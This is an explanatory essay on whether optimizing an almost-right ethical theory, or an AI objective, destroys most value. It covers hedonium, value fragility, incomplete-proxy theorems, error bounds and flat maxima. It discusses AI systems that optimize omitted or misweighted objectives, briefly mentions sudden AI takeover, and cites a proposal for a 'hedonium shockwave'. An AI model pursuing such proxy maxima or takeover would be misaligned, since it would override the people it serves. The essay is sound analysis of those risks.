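# Extreme optimization of a slightly mistaken ethical theory

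## The claim and its premises

Extreme optimization of a slightly mistaken ethical theory is a problem in moral philosophy and the study of advanced AI. It concerns a civilization that can choose among an enormous range of futures and picks the one that scores best on its ethical theory. Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that this would go badly wrong even if the theory were almost right, because the theory's errors would account for most of the top-scoring future's score. Others reply that an almost-right theory would still produce a very good future.

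Suppose the theory is a form of hedonism, which holds that only pleasure is good, and that its adherents have a precise definition of pleasure that fits every pleasure anyone has ever felt. They look for the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure, by this definition, per unit of resources. They find a small device that runs a single experience on a loop, and they send out probes to turn every reachable star system into copies of it. Matter in this state is called hedonium, a term Carl Shulman coined in 2012, according to *Hedonium*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to do the most good they can). Now suppose the definition was slightly wrong. Perhaps it tracked intensity and missed another feature that makes an intense experience worth having. All ordinary pleasures happen to have that feature, so the definition still fit them. The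 experience in the device lacks it, so the reachable universe now consists mostly of copies of a nearly worthless experience.

Some people want a future of roughly this kind. A post on the same forum, *Encouraging a hedonium shockwave as a long term cause area*, proposes such a shockwave as the ultimate goal of utilitarianism, using self-replicating probes that spread at close to the speed of light. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks warned that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it.

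### Theories as scoring functions

One can optimize an ethical theory once it assigns a number to every outcome, where an outcome is a whole history of the world. Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism does this directly: add up the pleasures by intensity and duration, and subtract the pains. Write A(x) for the score of outcome x on the adopted theory and T(x) for its true value. The discrepancy is D(x) = A(x) − T(x), so that

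A(x) = T(x) + D(x).

Optimizing the theory means choosing the available x with the highest A(x). In the hedonium case A is enormous, T is close to zero, and D makes up nearly all of the score. (The subtraction needs both functions to share a zero and a unit. They do if they agree about extinction and about one familiar good outcome.)

True value here means how good an outcome really is. A moral realist can take T to be the moral truth, which means the hedonists got a fact wrong. Someone who doubts that there are moral truths can instead take T to be the standard the hedonists would endorse after full reflection, so their mistake was to stop reflecting too soon. The argument works on both readings because it requires only a standard that the adopted theory can fail to match. It fails on the view that whatever a civilization now aims at is thereby good, because D is then zero everywhere.

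Theories built around duties are harder to write down as a score. Philosophers usually do it by counting the act as part of its own outcome, so that a broken promise lowers the score of any history that contains it. They call this consequentializing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a case where this isn't enough. Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking one of his own. The common-sense view is that Abe should keep his promise. But two broken promises are worse than one, other things being equal, so the history in which Abe breaks his gets a higher score on any impartial ranking. To match the common-sense view, Abe needs his own ranking, in which his own promise-breaking weighs more than other people's. Every agent then has a different function to maximize, and a whole civilization would still need a way to choose among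 them. Some theories also imply that someone can face a choice in which every available act is wrong. No numerical score can reproduce that verdict, because in any finite set of acts at least one has an outcome that no other outscores.

Another problem is that some outcomes may be incomparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* presents Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equal either, because then a slightly improved legal career would be better than the clarinet career, and intuitively it isn't. Given any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so if Raz is right, no scoring function can capture this case. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises this possibility as an objection to representing human values by utilities. *The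 Specification Trap* (2025) starts from Isaiah Berlin's view that liberty, equality and mercy share no common measure, and draws the stronger conclusion that no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. Philosophers disagree about whether such options are incomparable. John Broome argues that the comparisons are merely vague, as it can be vague whether a man is bald, while Ruth Chang argues that the two careers are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

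The argument may still apply even if values are incomparable. A civilization could drop the single score and keep every option that no other option beats on all values at once, but it would still have to pick one of those options to do anything with a galaxy. *The Specification Trap* makes the fair point that such methods defer the weighing of values without eliminating it.

### Optimization strength

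The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), proposed a measure of how hard something is optimizing. It needs a ranking of outcomes and a baseline, which is a probability distribution over the outcomes that would come about with no optimizer at work. Take the outcome that did come about, find the share of the baseline that ranks at least as high, and convert that share to bits:

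strength(x) = −log₂ P(a baseline outcome scores at least A(x)).

In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), getting the second best of eight equally likely outcomes is 2 bits of optimization, because two of the eight are at least that good and 2/8 is 2⁻². Getting an outcome in the top 1 in 100 is 6.6 bits, the top 1 in a million about 20, and the top 1 in a trillion about 40.

AI developers use a similar quantity when they have a language model write n answers and keep the one that scores highest on an automatic measure of quality. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) expresses the selection pressure as a KL divergence (a measure of how far the selection shifts the distribution of answers), which is at most log n − (n−1)/n. For n = 100 the bound is 5.2 bits, compared with 6.6 by Yudkowsky's measure, and for large n the difference approaches about 1.4 bits. By either measure,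 each additional bit requires roughly twice as many answers.

The figure depends heavily on the baseline. A pleasant city is extremely rare among possible arrangements of atoms but fairly common among the futures that people would produce anyway. So "40 bits" means little without a stated baseline, since it can describe a search through familiar options or through a space that nobody has any experience of. The measure also doesn't account for how much better one outcome is than another, so the second best of three outcomes counts the same whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this by measuring utility upward from the worst outcome, but then anyone can make the result arbitrarily small by adding a sufficiently terrible outcome with probability zero.

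More importantly for this argument, the bits measure only how highly an outcome ranks on the adopted theory, A. A universe of hedonium can rank in the top trillionth of outcomes under A but be ordinary under T.

### What it means to lose most of the value

Saying that the hedonists lost most of the value requires a scale. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), which William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse wrote for the research organisation Forethought, provides one. Extinction, meaning that the human population falls to zero and leaves no morally valuable successor, has value 0. The best feasible future has value 1. It is defined as a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, on a well-informed probability distribution, so it falls somewhat short of perfection.

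Gambles define the values between extinction, at 0, and the best feasible future, at 1. A future F has value p if getting F for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future and probability 1 − p of extinction. For example, a future worth 0.3 is as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. Futures worse than extinction get negative values by the same method. If extinction is exactly as good as a gamble with a one-third chance of the best feasible future and a two-thirds chance of F, then F is worth −0.5. MacAskill and Moorhouse call a future mostly great if it is worth more than 0.5, so "losing most of the value" means ending up below 0.5.

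The method works only for theories that rank every pair of gambles, do so transitively, and meet two further conditions from expected utility theory (continuity and independence). Someone who thinks some careers can't be compared will reject the first requirement, which MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves call a very substantive assumption. All four requirements are compatible with believing in duties, because a person can rank every outcome and still think it wrong to bring about the best one by certain means.

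A future can score low on this scale without being bleak. Forethought estimates that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies. On a theory that is linear in resources, so that twice the resources, used equally well, yield twice the value, a future worth 0.01 could have 200 million galaxies full of superb lives and the rest empty. Its inhabitants might never notice that anything was missing. But the score also implies that a 2% chance of the best feasible future, with a 98% chance of extinction, would be better than the certainty of those 200 million galaxies. Many people will find that hard to accept. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that such verdicts are not intuitively obvious, and they distinguish hoping for a gamble from choosing it, since imposing large risks on other people may be wrong even when the gamble is the better prospect. They also call a theory "fussy" if it places few likely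 futures above 0.5 and "easygoing" if it places many there.

### Value fragility and the four premises

In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith named the pessimistic claim "value fragility" and defined it in terms of two agents whose values differ slightly after each has reflected on them. The claim is that one should expect, by default, a future optimized very intensely for the first agent's reflective values to be "quite low in value" by the second agent's.

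Carlsmith then offers a revised version that leaves reflection out. If an AI fills the world with paperclips, the result is just as poor by human standards whether or not the AI would have preferred staples on reflection. The revised claim is that when two value systems differ at least slightly, a future optimized intensely for one will be quite low in value according to the other. The claim about mistaken ethical theories is the case where the first system is the adopted theory and the second is true value. Carlsmith acknowledges a problem with this revision, which is that unreflective values may contradict themselves, making it unclear what optimizing them would mean.

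The revised wording also drops "by default", and as a strict generalization it is false. Carlsmith points out that someone who wants at least one paperclip to exist will be perfectly content in a paperclip maximizer's universe. The maximizer would not be content with a single paperclip, so fragility can hold in only one direction. The claim is easier to defend as a statement of what to expect when we know nothing special about the two value systems, but it then needs a supporting reason.

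Yudkowsky's examples of futures that lack one component of human values give part of the reason. Carlsmith's earlier essay *An even deeper atheism* (2024) gives a more general part, a form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide to a goal once people make it the target. A slightly wrong function may correlate well with true value within a limited range of options, but extreme optimization searches a far larger range, where the correlation breaks down. A top score on the wrong function is then no evidence about true value, so the expected value of the result is only that of a random point in the larger space. For most value systems, a random arrangement of matter is worth very little.

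Written out as premises, the argument is this:

1. The adopted theory matches true value in familiar cases but errs somewhere.
2. Strong optimization selects outcomes far from the familiar cases.
3. Among those outcomes the errors dominate, so that differences in discrepancy, more than differences in true value, determine which outcome scores highest.
4. Outcomes chosen in that way hold little true value.

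Denying premise 1 means that the civilization's theory is either exactly right or too far off in ordinary life to count as slightly mistaken. Denying premise 2 means that even a very selective civilization would end up somewhere familiar, because the best-scoring outcomes are there or because it deliberately holds back. Denying premise 3 means that the theory stays roughly right for unfamiliar outcomes. Denying premise 4 means that errors can steer the choice without most of the value being lost.

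How much optimization premise 2 requires depends on how similar the two value systems are. Carlsmith points out that paperclips are a poor guide here, because human values and paperclip-making are very different, and even weak optimization for one yields almost nothing of the other. By contrast, total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare, and average utilitarianism, which ranks them by welfare per person, will often favour the same option when few are available, and it takes a search over more options to find cases where they disagree.

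Premise 3 does not follow from premise 2. Suppose a theory were right about pleasure and wrong only about how much broken promises matter. A universe of hedonium would be as strange as any outcome could be, but there would be no discrepancy, since it contains no promises. A discrepancy arises only if the theory is wrong about the kind of outcome the optimizer pursues. Carlsmith says that the argument is not airtight and that someone needs to say much more about when and why the correlation breaks down, so premise 3 is the one that most needs support.

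Premise 4 adds a further assumption. Suppose that among the strange futures available, true value varies only between 0.7 and 0.9, while the discrepancy varies between −5 and 5. The discrepancy will almost entirely determine which future is chosen, but the civilization will still get a true value of at least 0.7. A random universe also isn't worthless on every view. For someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering, a universe of rocks or paperclips is close to ideal, so a civilization that ended up there by optimizing hard for the wrong theory would have lost very little.

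## Leaving one component out of a theory of value

The best-known examples of value fragility come from Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009), which describes minds that have almost all of human values but lack one component. One mind lacks boredom, the human desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time, as far out into space as it can reach. Another has nearly the whole specification of which feelings people enjoy, but not the idea that the feelings should be about something real. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. In the converse case, a mind values everything humans value except subjective experience, and it makes genuine discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether such a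 mind is possible. He considers all of these futures close to worthless.

Yudkowsky claims that more than one component is critical, meaning that losing it alone would destroy all value, but he doesn't claim this of every component: "Not every single blow will shatter all value." The essay doesn't say how many components are critical. In the comments, which appear under the title *What is human morals and metamorals?*, one reader argued that many human values would probably survive in some futures. Another replied that this doesn't help if a single critical value is lost, and added that humans may or may not have any critical values.

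Yudkowsky argues that even a very intelligent mind would not see this as a mistake, because it would judge by the values it has. By those values the endless replay is the best possible future, so the mind would have no wish to bring boredom back. It would not need boredom to succeed, either. Trying new things is useful up to a point, but an efficient optimizer explores only while further search is worth the time and effort, and then repeats the best option it has found. The human taste for a steady trickle of novelty is a particular product of evolution. One commenter rated the chance that an evolved alien species would share it as "medium", compared with "high" for something like pleasure and pain and "low" for a sense of humour.

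The argument from omission applies only to things that are good in themselves, so some omissions do no harm. A commenter gave the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, which judged positions with a function of 8,000 parts. Someone who threw all of them away could still rebuild an equally good player from the goal of winning at chess, because the parts mattered only as means to that goal. Another commenter replied that people value many of their "parts" for their own sake. A Deep Blue that enjoyed the 8,000 parts themselves would consider their loss a disaster even if it kept winning.

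### Changing the definition of happiness

Yudkowsky has also made a stronger claim, which Carlsmith quotes. He imagines an AI that optimizes the future for an exact, 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness. If someone starts to "mutate" the definition, he says, the value of what the AI creates "falls off rapidly". This claim covers small changes in general, while the essay claimed only that certain omissions are fatal.

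An earlier exchange shows how a small change could do this. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed machines that would learn to recognize happiness from human faces, voices and body language, then use what they learned as their basic emotional values. In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky defended an earlier warning that such a machine would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Suppose its training examples are pictures of smiles, frowns, cats, a boat and a car. A category of "smile" that includes molecular smiley faces fits these examples just as well as one that excludes them, because none of the pictures shows one. People exclude them because of other things they value, but those values didn't affect how they sorted the pictures.

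So a definition of happiness may be slightly wrong because it omits a condition that every familiar case happened to meet. *On the fragility of values* also traces the problem to the initial definition of values, and holds that values are reasonably robust once someone has fully spelled them out. The smiley faces example shows that some small changes to a definition are disastrous, but not that most are.

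### How an omitted good disappears

An optimizer can destroy a good by putting the resources it depends on to another use. *OptArgus* (2026), a study of errors in mathematical models that language models write for optimization software, gives an everyday example. If the model of a company's workforce leaves out the cost of firing people, layoffs are free in the model, and the software may schedule repeated firing and rehiring to adjust capacity.

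Suppose a civilization has 100 units of resources to divide among pleasure, knowledge and friendship, and each unit produces one unit of the chosen good, giving amounts p, k and f. Its theory of value treats pleasure and knowledge correctly but leaves out friendship. According to the theory, any unit spent on friendship would produce more value if spent on one of the other goods, so the civilization spends 50 on pleasure, 50 on knowledge and nothing on friendship. How bad this is depends on how the goods combine.

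- If true value is √p + √k + √f, the best division is 33.3 units each, worth 17.3. The actual division is worth 14.1, a loss of about 18%.
- If true value is the cube root of p × k × f, the best division is again 33.3 each, worth 33.3. The actual division is worth nothing.

The civilization makes the same mistake and takes the same actions in both cases. If value is the sum of square roots, more pleasure and knowledge can partly make up for the lack of friendship, and the future is still worth 0.82 on the scale from extinction to the best feasible future. If value is the product, no amount of pleasure and knowledge can make up for that lack. The argument therefore depends on whether the goods can substitute for one another.

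How goods combine also determines what follows from the fact that people value many things. The entry *complexity of value* reproduces the philosopher William Frankena's long list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including life, consciousness, health, strength, pleasures, contentment, truth and knowledge. If n goods combine as a sum of square roots, omitting one leaves √((n − 1)/n) of the best value, which is 98% for a list of 30, so each omission loses less value as the list grows. If the goods multiply, omitting any one of them still destroys all the value, and a longer list contains more goods that a theory could omit.

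There are intermediate cases too. Economists often use the formula

T = ((pʳ + kʳ + fʳ)/3)^(1/r),

where r measures how easily one good can replace another. At r = 1 only the total matters, and as r approaches 0 the formula approaches the cube root of the product. The share of the best value that remains after the omission is (2/3)^(1/r − 1).

| r | Value left after omitting friendship |
| --- | --- |
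| 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.37 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 3% |
| approaching 0 | approaching 0% |

A civilization can therefore lose most of the value even if no good is strictly essential. (The case r = 0.5 ranks outcomes exactly as the sum of square roots does. The loss is larger because this formula is linear in resources, while doubling the resources raises the sum of square roots by only 41%.)

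### The theorem on incomplete objectives

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which optimizing an incomplete objective is certain to end badly. In its model, a human cares about L attributes of the world, and a robot changes the world on the human's behalf. The human's utility U is continuous and increases with every attribute. Because resources are limited, a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and increases with every attribute. More of one attribute therefore leaves less room for the others. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot's objective, called the proxy, is continuous and increases with each attribute it includes, but it omits at least one. The robot moves the world through feasible states and eventually brings the proxy to its maximum, or increases it without limit if there is no maximum.

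Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute a little, use the room this frees to raise an included one, and score higher. They note that this result is unsurprising and that the final state may not be bad.

The second theorem gives the condition for a bad outcome. Suppose that for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact, meaning that it includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable. Then, for any incomplete proxy and any u, however low, optimization eventually brings utility down to u or below, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This is because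 the set of states with utility of at least u is compact, so one of its states has the highest proxy score in the set. From that state, the robot can still raise the score by lowering an omitted attribute and raising an included one. So the states with the highest scores lie outside the set, where utility is below u.

The condition is also necessary. If it fails, the robot can fully optimize some incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to some fixed level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a simpler sufficient condition. Utility and resource cost must each be a sum of separate contributions from the attributes, and the marginal cost of each attribute must stay above some positive number. Each attribute must also have steadily diminishing returns, meaning that as it grows, the utility gained per unit of cost falls toward zero without ever rising.

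The size of the loss depends heavily on the floor, the lowest value each attribute can take. In the paper's main example, the designers of a content recommendation platform care about the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. Utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly, and the same happens with any other pair of attributes. The best feasible state has 5 of each attribute, for a utility of 20. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, and no attribute can go below zero, the platform ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a utility of 14.1. That 29% loss is poor but hardly catastrophic. Utility can become arbitrarily low only if attributes can become arbitrarily bad, as community well-being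 might if it can turn into misery.

The theorem applies to the three-goods example, even though friendship can't fall below zero, if one measures each good by the logarithm of its amount. Running out of a good then corresponds to minus infinity, so the measure has no lower bound. When value is the product of the goods, any positive level of value requires some minimum amount of every good. The set of states above that level is therefore compact, and optimization drives value toward zero. When value is the sum of the goods' square roots, pleasure and knowledge can provide 14.1 by themselves. The set is then compact only for levels above 14.1, so the theorem's reasoning guarantees a fall only to 14.1. In this example, whether the compactness condition holds at every positive level depends on whether the other goods can substitute for friendship.

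The model also assumes that pursuing one good never produces another as a side effect. A commenter on *On the fragility of values* pointed out that the modern world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide although nobody is trying to maximize it. Similarly, if friends make better researchers, a civilization that cares only about pleasure and knowledge will still have friendships. Yudkowsky's point about exploration applies here too, so the civilization will have only as much friendship as is useful. Strong optimization could eliminate even that amount, because a wider search may find researchers who work better alone.

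### People who endorse the supposedly worthless futures

Yudkowsky's examples differ in how plausible a total loss of value is. Discoveries are plausibly worthless in a universe where nobody experiences anything, in which case consciousness works like a factor in a product, and the total is zero without it. The loss from leaving out boredom is less clear because it depends on how much repeated experiences are worth. A universe filled with copies of one good moment is worth no more than that moment if the copies add nothing, but it loses no value through repetition if each copy counts in full.

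Carlsmith reports that a decent number of people, including several friends, accept the second view or would be content with experience machines, devices that provide perfect experiences without any contact with reality. Carlsmith also knows a few people who are much less convinced than Yudkowsky that moral importance depends on consciousness. For these people, the examples describe futures that have lost little or nothing, so they support value fragility only for someone who already accepts a contested account of what is valuable. Yudkowsky acknowledges the dispute in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, which asks whether people should care about the things that make them happy apart from the happiness itself, and concedes that moralists have often gone astray by caring about things other than happiness, as with laws against oral sex.

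One reply is that the hedonists would come to value novelty and contact with reality after enough reflection. Carlsmith calls this kind of convergence a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. A better reply is that the argument requires only that some component be critical, not that it be the one Yudkowsky chose. A hedonist who sees nothing wrong with repetition can still agree that a universe of unconscious pleasure-machines would be worthless. If thoughtful people disagree about whether novelty matters, at least some of them have a theory that omits something valuable or includes something worthless.

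Wrongly including a component may lose less value than wrongly omitting one. Suppose that friendship has no value, but the civilization's theory includes it and spends a third of the resources on it. If true value is √p + √k, the loss is again 18%. If it is √(p × k), so that pleasure and knowledge are both essential, the loss is a third. Both losses are much smaller than the total loss that an omission can cause, which is a reason to include a component when in doubt. A hedonist could object that novelty and contact with reality don't take a share of the resources, but restrict which pleasures count. If a simulated love affair takes a billionth of the resources of a real one, then insisting on real ones loses almost all the value that a hedonist thinks is possible.

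### Errors other than omission

According to Carlsmith, Katja Grace has pointed out that leaving a component out altogether is also an unusual way to be slightly wrong. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth raised a similar point about Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. An objective can include everything people care about and still be simpler than their values, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

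The objection has some force even when the goods multiply, because a theory that badly undervalues a good can do far better than one that omits it entirely. Let true value be the cube root of p × k × f, and suppose the civilization maximizes p × k × f^0.1, which gives friendship only a tenth of its proper weight. It then spends 4.8 units on friendship and achieves 66% of the maximum value. With a hundredth of the proper weight, it achieves 32%.

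But an objective that includes every good can still lead to a bad outcome. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study objectives that increase with every attribute people care about and differ from people's values only in how they trade the attributes off. A feasible state is Pareto optimal if no attribute can rise without another falling. They prove that, when the attributes are bounded, some objective of this kind leads to a true value of η or less exactly when some Pareto-optimal state has a true value of η or less. In their example, an AI runs a restaurant, and its objective increases with both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. At least one such objective leads it to sacrifice satisfaction completely for more meals.

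The error can look small in the example of the three goods. Let true value again be the cube root of their product, and let the adopted theory be (1.01p + k + f)/3. At a division of 40, 30 and 30, the theory gives 33.5 and the true value is 33.0, so the theory will seem almost exactly right in a society that has always divided its resources fairly evenly. But the theory scores a unit of pleasure 1% higher than a unit of either other good, however much pleasure there already is. Its highest score therefore goes to 100 units of pleasure and nothing else, which has a true value of zero. Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that such objectives exist and don't estimate how likely anyone is to adopt one.

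A theory can also go wrong by valuing something extra. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that maximizes its average reward over time. The agent receives a large reward M for reaching its real goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. Suppose the adopted reward is correct except that it also gives M/20 for being in an intermediate state on the way to the goal. The agent then averages more by staying in that state and collecting M/20 at every step than by going on, so it never reaches the goal.

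## What makes a mistake small, and when a small mistake costs little

So far the size of a mistake has been a poor guide to how much value it loses. An extra 1% on the weight of pleasure led to a worthless future, while giving friendship a tenth of its proper weight preserved two-thirds of the value. Value fragility is true of some errors, and its opposite, graceful degradation, is true of others. Graceful degradation is the claim that a small error in the theory loses only a small share of the value. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research note, points out that putting a minus sign in front of a theory is "essentially a one-bit change" yet produces the worst possible outcome. It adds that small changes usually have small effects.

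An ethical theory can be slightly mistaken in several ways, each small by a different measure, and these measures can't be converted into one another. It may give a good the wrong weight, such as counting pleasure as 60% of a good life when it should count for half, which is a small mistake in percentage points. It may draw the boundary of a concept in the wrong place, like a category of smiles that includes molecular smiley faces, which is a small mistake if it affects few borderline cases. It may have the wrong sign on one item, which takes only a short correction to fix. Or it may be exactly right except in a few cases that people rarely meet.

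### Measuring the distance between two theories

In an essay, Katja Grace doubted that even the smallest distance between a description of the good and the good itself would lose everything. The AI researchers Alex Turner and John Wentworth then argued about this. Wentworth replied that nobody has defined the distance. Two theories that seem close to a person may be far apart in the terms an AI uses to represent the world. He thought value might not be very fragile by the human measure of closeness, but it certainly is by many mathematically simple measures.

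Turner, reviewing the debate later, objected that this leaves out the process that leads from a written theory to an outcome. On Turner's account, fragility is how much the value of the outcome changes when the motives of whoever steers the future change by some amount and the rest of the process stays fixed. That depends on the process as well as on the change in motives. A superintelligent maximizer will do more damage with a flawed theory than a milder optimizer that stops short of the top-scoring option. So two people can agree on how far a theory is from the truth and still disagree about how much damage it would do, because one imagines a sudden takeover by a maximizer and the other a slow process with many chances for correction.

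Wentworth defended leaving the process out because one answer could then apply to many scenarios. The scenario would determine which measure of distance to use. If an AI takes over suddenly, the relevant distance probably depends on which outcomes are similar under the AI's own concepts. If companies run by AIs compete, outcomes with similar economic results might count as close.

They nearly agreed on a formulation by Wentworth. In the notation above, the problem is to find the errors D for which the outcome with the highest A is also nearly the best by T, given some limits on which outcomes are reachable. Turner liked this formulation but had not decided whether there were good theorems to find. Some simple ones exist, and the simplest supports graceful degradation.

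### A theory that is never far wrong

Suppose the discrepancy is at most ε, in either direction, for every available outcome. Let a be the outcome that scores highest on the adopted theory, and t the outcome that is truly best.

1. T(a) ≥ A(a) − ε, because the theory overrates a by at most ε.
2. A(a) ≥ A(t), because a has the highest score.
3. A(t) ≥ T(t) − ε, because the theory underrates t by at most ε.

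Putting these together gives T(a) ≥ T(t) − 2ε. Optimizing the adopted theory loses at most 2ε of true value.

The proof doesn't depend on optimization strength, so the bound holds for a search through a hundred outcomes or through every possible arrangement of matter. The bound also allows fairly large errors. On MacAskill and Moorhouse's scale, optimizing a theory that is never off by more than 0.05 yields a future worth at least 0.9. Any ε below 0.25 is enough for a mostly great future, though such a theory could misjudge every future by nearly a quarter of the distance between extinction and the best future. Turner mentions a version for an agent that acts and collects value step by step, in which the loss is at most 2ε per step. These losses add up over a long history, but so does the value, so the importance of the total loss depends on how large ε is relative to the value available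 at each step.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay inferred from this bound that Goodhart's law is a problem of generalization. An approximation that stays close everywhere does no serious harm, so the harm must come from theories that are close in one region and far off in another. That seems right, but staying close everywhere is a strong assumption. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the work by Cross and colleagues, accepts that a limit on the largest error rules out the most severe outcomes as the limit shrinks. But it doubts that anyone could ensure such a limit, since changing the theory at a tiny set of outcomes can drastically alter the largest error.

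### Rounded peaks

If true value has a rounded peak, small errors cost even less than the 2ε bound allows. Suppose a civilization chooses a single number x, such as the share of its resources that goes to pleasure. Near the best choice t, true value is approximately

T(x) = T(t) − (c/2)(x − t)²,

where c measures how sharply the peak curves. Let the adopted theory be A(x) = T(x) + εh(x), where h is some smooth function and ε sets the size of the error. The adopted theory peaks where its slope is zero, which means that −c(x − t) + εh′ = 0. The choice therefore moves by εh′/c, and putting this into the formula for T gives

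loss = ε²(h′)²/(2c).

The loss is proportional to the square of the error, so halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter. This is because the ground near the top of a rounded peak is almost level, so a small step sideways loses little height.

For example, let a share x of the resources go to pleasure and the rest to friendship, and let true value be √(x(1 − x)). The two goods deserve equal weight, so the best division is half and half, which gives a value of 0.5. Suppose the adopted theory gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Maximizing x^0.6 × (1 − x)^0.4 then puts 60% of the resources into pleasure, and true value is √0.24, or about 0.49, which is 2% below the best.

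| Weight on pleasure (0.5 is right) | Value lost |
| --- | --- |
| 0.55 | 0.5% |
| 0.6 | 2% |
| 0.7 | 8% |
| 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 40% |
| 0.99 | 80% |

The future stays mostly great until the weight on pleasure passes 0.93. In the earlier example, the extra 1% on pleasure did far more harm because that theory also treated the goods as interchangeable, which they were not. Here the theory has the right formula for combining the goods and is wrong only about the weights.

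Wentworth sketched a version of the rounded peak with many dimensions. Around the best state of the world, true value falls steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. If the reachable states differ from the best one only in the flat directions, any nearby one is nearly as good. An error that moves the choice in a steep direction causes a large loss. This is consistent with the formula above, where a sharper peak (a larger c) means a smaller loss, because the formula holds fixed the error in the theory rather than the shift in the choice. A given shift loses more value on a sharper peak, but a given error in the theory produces a smaller shift there, which more than compensates. So even in this well-behaved case, how fragile value is depends on whether one measures the error in the theory or in what the theory recommends.

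### Flat maxima in decision analysis

Decision researchers have long known that the best choice is often only slightly better than the choices near it, which they call a flat maximum. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, wrote that people had "rediscovered, with dismay, perhaps a dozen times" that maxima in decision analysis are flat. Flat maxima dismayed psychologists who paid the subjects of perceptual experiments for good answers, because the payments gave subjects little reason to answer in the best way.

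In an example from von Winterfeldt and Edwards, a subject judges which of two objects is brighter, earning a cent for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. The subject chooses the first object whenever the probability that it is brighter exceeds some cutoff p. The best cutoff is one half. If all probabilities are equally common, expected earnings are ½ + p − p² cents, which comes to 0.75 at the best cutoff and 0.69 at a cutoff of one quarter or three quarters. Even a cutoff that far off lowers expected earnings by only about 8%, and choosing a new cutoff at random on every trial lowers them by only about 11%. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards argue that bad choices lose similarly little whenever the options lie on a continuum or are numerous and closely spaced. They offer this as an explanation of how the world keeps functioning although people decide so badly.

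Some of this flatness arises because the subject has little to lose. A subject who never looks at the objects and always gives the same answer is right half the time, and so still earns two-thirds as much as a perfect decision-maker. A civilization has no such baseline payoff if the wrong future is worth nothing.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, found similar flatness when the weights in predictive formulas were changed. This is closer to the case of a theory with wrong weights. The formulas add up several scores, such as a student's test results, grades and college selectivity, to predict an outcome, such as how faculty will later rate the student. Dawes compared the best possible weights with equal weights and with random weights that had the correct signs. The figures are correlations between prediction and result.

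| What the formula predicts | Random weights | Equal weights | Best weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a patient is neurotic or psychotic | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year graduate grades | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The comparison overstates how well the best weights predict, because the analysts chose them using the same students they were tested on. When the analysts fitted weights to some of the students and tested them on others, equal weights predicted both grades and faculty ratings better than the fitted weights did.

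Dawes also describes a dispute over which bullet the Denver police should use. The parties could not agree on how to weigh stopping power against the risk of serious injury and the danger to bystanders. Two researchers suggested equal weights, which led to a bullet that everyone accepted. It stopped attackers more effectively than the standard bullet and was less likely to injure people. Disagreement about the weights mattered less than the parties had assumed, because some options improved on the old bullet in every respect.

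### When goods compete

Formulas with quite different weights mostly agree, but Dawes says this general result seems to hold only if the quantities being weighted are not negatively correlated. He notes that X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80 when X and Y are unrelated. If X and Y have equal variance and correlation ρ, the correlation between the two formulas is (4 + 5ρ)/(5 + 4ρ). This is 0.5 at ρ = −0.5, zero at ρ = −0.8, and −1 at ρ = −1, where the formulas rank all the options in opposite orders.

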